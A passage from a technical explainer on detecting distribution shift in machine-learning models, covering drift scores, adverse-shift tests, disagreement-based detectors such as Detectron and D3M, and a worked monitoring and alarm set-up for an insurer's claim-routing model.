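where the importances wᵢ add up to 1. If a feature with an importance of 0.4 has a drift of 0.5 and no other feature changes, S is 0.2. The same drift in a feature with an importance of 0.01 gives only 0.005.

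Soukup and colleagues retrained one model whenever this method detected drift, and over a year that model stayed more accurate than one they never retrained. Regular retraining would probably have helped too, so this isn't strong evidence for the weights. The importances also describe the model's behavior on the reference data, so a column that was constant during training may have an importance of zero even if the model would respond badly to new values in it. S is also zero in the four-cell example, because it adds up results for single features.

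Tests for adverse shift change the null hypothesis instead. In D-SOS, one such test, the null hypothesis is that the current sample is not substantially worse than the reference sample, even if the two differ. The analyst scores how bad each row is, for example by the model's uncertainty about it, and the test checks whether the current sample has too many of the highest scores.

Whether a difference raises an alarm depends heavily on the score used. In a demonstration on iris flowers, the current sample contained only flowers from the densest part of the data. A score based on how unusual each flower was raised no alarm, but scores based on prediction errors and on uncertainty did, because two similar species overlap in that part of the data. Unlike prediction errors, uncertainty can be measured without labels, but it is only useful if the model becomes less confident when it is wrong, which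 the toxic comment classifiers described earlier often didn't.

### Disagreement between models

Another approach looks for inputs on which the training data don't determine the answer. If two models do equally well on the training data but disagree about a new input, at least one of them must be wrong about it. Ginsberg and colleagues' Detectron, described earlier, trains new classifiers to match the training labels but disagree with the deployed model on the current batch.

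Its training objective puts agreement on the training data ahead of disagreement on the batch. With m inputs in the batch, each disagreement counts for 1/(m + 1), so disagreeing on the whole batch counts for less than getting one more training example right. Ginsberg sets the threshold by running the procedure 100 times on batches from the original distribution and taking the number of disagreements that only 5% of these runs reach. With 50 images from CIFAR-10.1, the test detected the shift 83% of the time.

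The result depends on how flexible the classifiers are. In a small example with a curved boundary between two classes, straight-line classifiers couldn't disagree on any new points. Quadratic ones disagreed only on points far from the training data, while more flexible ones disagreed even on nearby points. Neural networks trained for too long disagree on every batch, shifted or not, which makes the test useless.

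The Detectron also requires the training data and a new round of training for every batch. D3M, by Nguyen and colleagues, avoids both. It trains the model's last layer to represent a range of plausible classifiers instead of a single one. For each batch, it draws many sets of predictions from this range and records the largest share of inputs on which any set disagrees with the model's usual predictions. It raises an alarm if this share is unusually high compared with the shares for batches from held-out reference data.

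The table shows how often several methods, given 50 inputs, detected three shifts that reduced accuracy. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph nodes, and its shift is a change of hospital.

| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Domain classifier | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Deep-kernel MMD | 27% | 5% | 69% |
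| Black box shift detection | 46% | 12% | 87% |

The disagreement methods did clearly better on the images, but a domain classifier did best on the heart disease data, where D3M's results had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. Nguyen and colleagues report using a 10% false alarm rate throughout, but their 83% for the Detectron on CIFAR-10.1 is the same figure Ginsberg reports at a 5% rate. If they reused the earlier result, the comparison is biased toward D3M.

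D3M was also tested on hospital records. A model trained on patients from before 2018 hardly lost accuracy in later years, and D3M's alarm rate stayed close to the chosen false alarm rate. When a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 was applied to data that included older patients, accuracy fell and every method raised an alarm.

If the correct label for each input has not changed, as the theory behind D3M assumes, a rise in the model's error implies that some other plausible classifier will disagree with the model more often than before. Nguyen and colleagues also try to prove the converse, that more disagreement implies a higher error, but their proof requires the disagreement rate to rise by more than twice TV. This is impossible because the disagreement rate is the probability of a set of inputs, which can't change by more than TV. An alarm from D3M is therefore a reason to doubt the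 model's predictions, but it doesn't prove that they have become worse.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a flaw in the Detectron's training objective. Standard training can't directly optimize the number of disagreements because it isn't a smooth function, so the Detectron uses a smooth substitute. They prove that a classifier can optimize this substitute perfectly and still not disagree as much as possible, even with unlimited data. They propose a replacement without this flaw and report that it gives the test higher power.

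### Reproducing the shift on labeled data

Leest and colleagues estimate the harm directly by recreating the shift in old data whose labels are known. Suppose the age column is now missing for 60% of customers, and the share of customers from Germany has risen. The method removes age from 60% of the old rows and fills the gaps as the live system does. It then gives the German rows more weight, runs the model and compares its predictions with the known labels.

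Data faults need to be distinguished from real changes in the customers because the two affect the labels differently. In one test, Leest and colleagues reweighted reference data to estimate the F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false positives) of a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. The estimate's average error was 0.01 when customers really had become less active, but 0.16 when a failed database join had set activity to zero for half of them. In the second case, assuming that nothing had changed would have given an error of only 0.09.

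They then combined simulated faults with real differences between customers. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, in percentage points, when the fault was missing data.

| Estimate | 12 benchmark datasets | Music subscribers | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 4.8 | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| Reweight only | 4.0 | 9.9 | 3.5 |
| Reproduce faults and reweight | 2.6 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

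The combined method usually performed best, but not on F1 score for loan defaults. It assumes that the system logs which faults occurred, that some columns are unaffected, and that those columns capture how the customers have changed. It also assumes that, among customers who are alike in those columns, the other features and the labels follow the same pattern as before.

In a 12-week simulation where these assumptions failed, the labels arrived after 37 days, and the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled in week 8. The model's performance dropped sharply, but the estimate didn't show it.

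The same simulation gave more encouraging results for repairs. In week 6, a failed join affected many customers, but fixing it would hardly have helped the model. A less obvious error in how the system recorded payment types hurt the model more. In week 12, replacing outdated activity data would even have lowered the F1 score.

### A worked set-up for a table with 200 columns

Suppose an insurer has a model that uses 200 columns of data to send each of 20,000 claims a day to the right department. The insurer has stored a year of inputs, and its staff can label a claim in a few minutes. The reference sample is 100,000 claims from the period on which the developers validated the model. Before comparing samples, the team removes claim numbers, timestamps and software versions.

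| What the team checks | Window | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Single columns | One day | Largest scaled distance among the 200 columns |
| All columns together | One day | Accuracy of a domain classifier on held-out claims |
| Model output | One day | KS distance for the model's confidence |
| Pairs of columns | One week | Largest scaled χ² among the 19,900 pairs |
| Labels | One week | Errors among 200 randomly chosen claims |

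The team measures distance with KS for numeric columns and TV for categorical ones. It divides each column's distance by its median over the past year, so that columns that normally vary a lot don't dominate. It does the same for pairs, after grouping each column's values into at most four bins. The domain classifier uses decision trees, which can represent interactions. All claims from one customer go into the same half of the data. The classifier might still miss a single changed pair among 200 columns, so the team checks pairs separately.

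To calibrate the first three checks, the team computes each statistic for all 365 past days. A check raises an alarm when the new day's value exceeds all the past values. If nothing has changed and the days are exchangeable, the new value is the largest of the 366 with probability 1/366, so each check gives about one false alarm a year. The pairs check uses the past 52 weeks in the same way. Its false alarm probability is 1/53 per week, so it also gives about one false alarm a year.

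This calibration accounts for dependence among claims on the same day, for searching through many columns, and for any constant difference from the reference sample. It doesn't account for trends or yearly cycles. The team should remove past incidents from the history, because a single bad day would otherwise set the threshold for a year.

With this much data, a KS test at the 5% level would detect gaps of about 0.01. The team therefore also requires an unscaled distance of at least 0.03 before raising an alarm on a single column, and only logs smaller changes. It can check this tolerance by simulating shifts of different sizes in the labeled validation data and finding the size at which accuracy starts to fall.

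Only the weekly labels can detect a change in p(y|x) that leaves the inputs unchanged. If the model normally gets 5% of claims wrong, the team expects 10 errors in 200. An alarm set at 19 or more errors would go off falsely in about 0.6% of weeks, or roughly once in three years. If the error rate doubled to 10%, this check would detect it within one week 63% of the time and within two weeks 86%.

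After an alarm, the team takes these steps:

1. Look for a data fault, such as a failed join, a new category code or a jump in missing values. If there is one, repair it before considering retraining, because a model trained on faulty data will learn the fault.
2. Find where the samples differ, using the columns or pairs with the largest statistics and the claims that the domain classifier most confidently labels as current. Read about fifty of those claims.
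3. Estimate the harm by labeling another 200 claims from the affected group. If labeling will take too long, reproduce the shift on the validation data.
4. If accuracy has fallen, send the affected claims to staff until a repaired or retrained model performs well on newly labeled claims.
5. If the shift is harmless and likely to last, add recent claims to the reference sample and recompute the past year's statistics against it. Keep the original reference sample as well, so that a long series of small, accepted changes doesn't go unnoticed.
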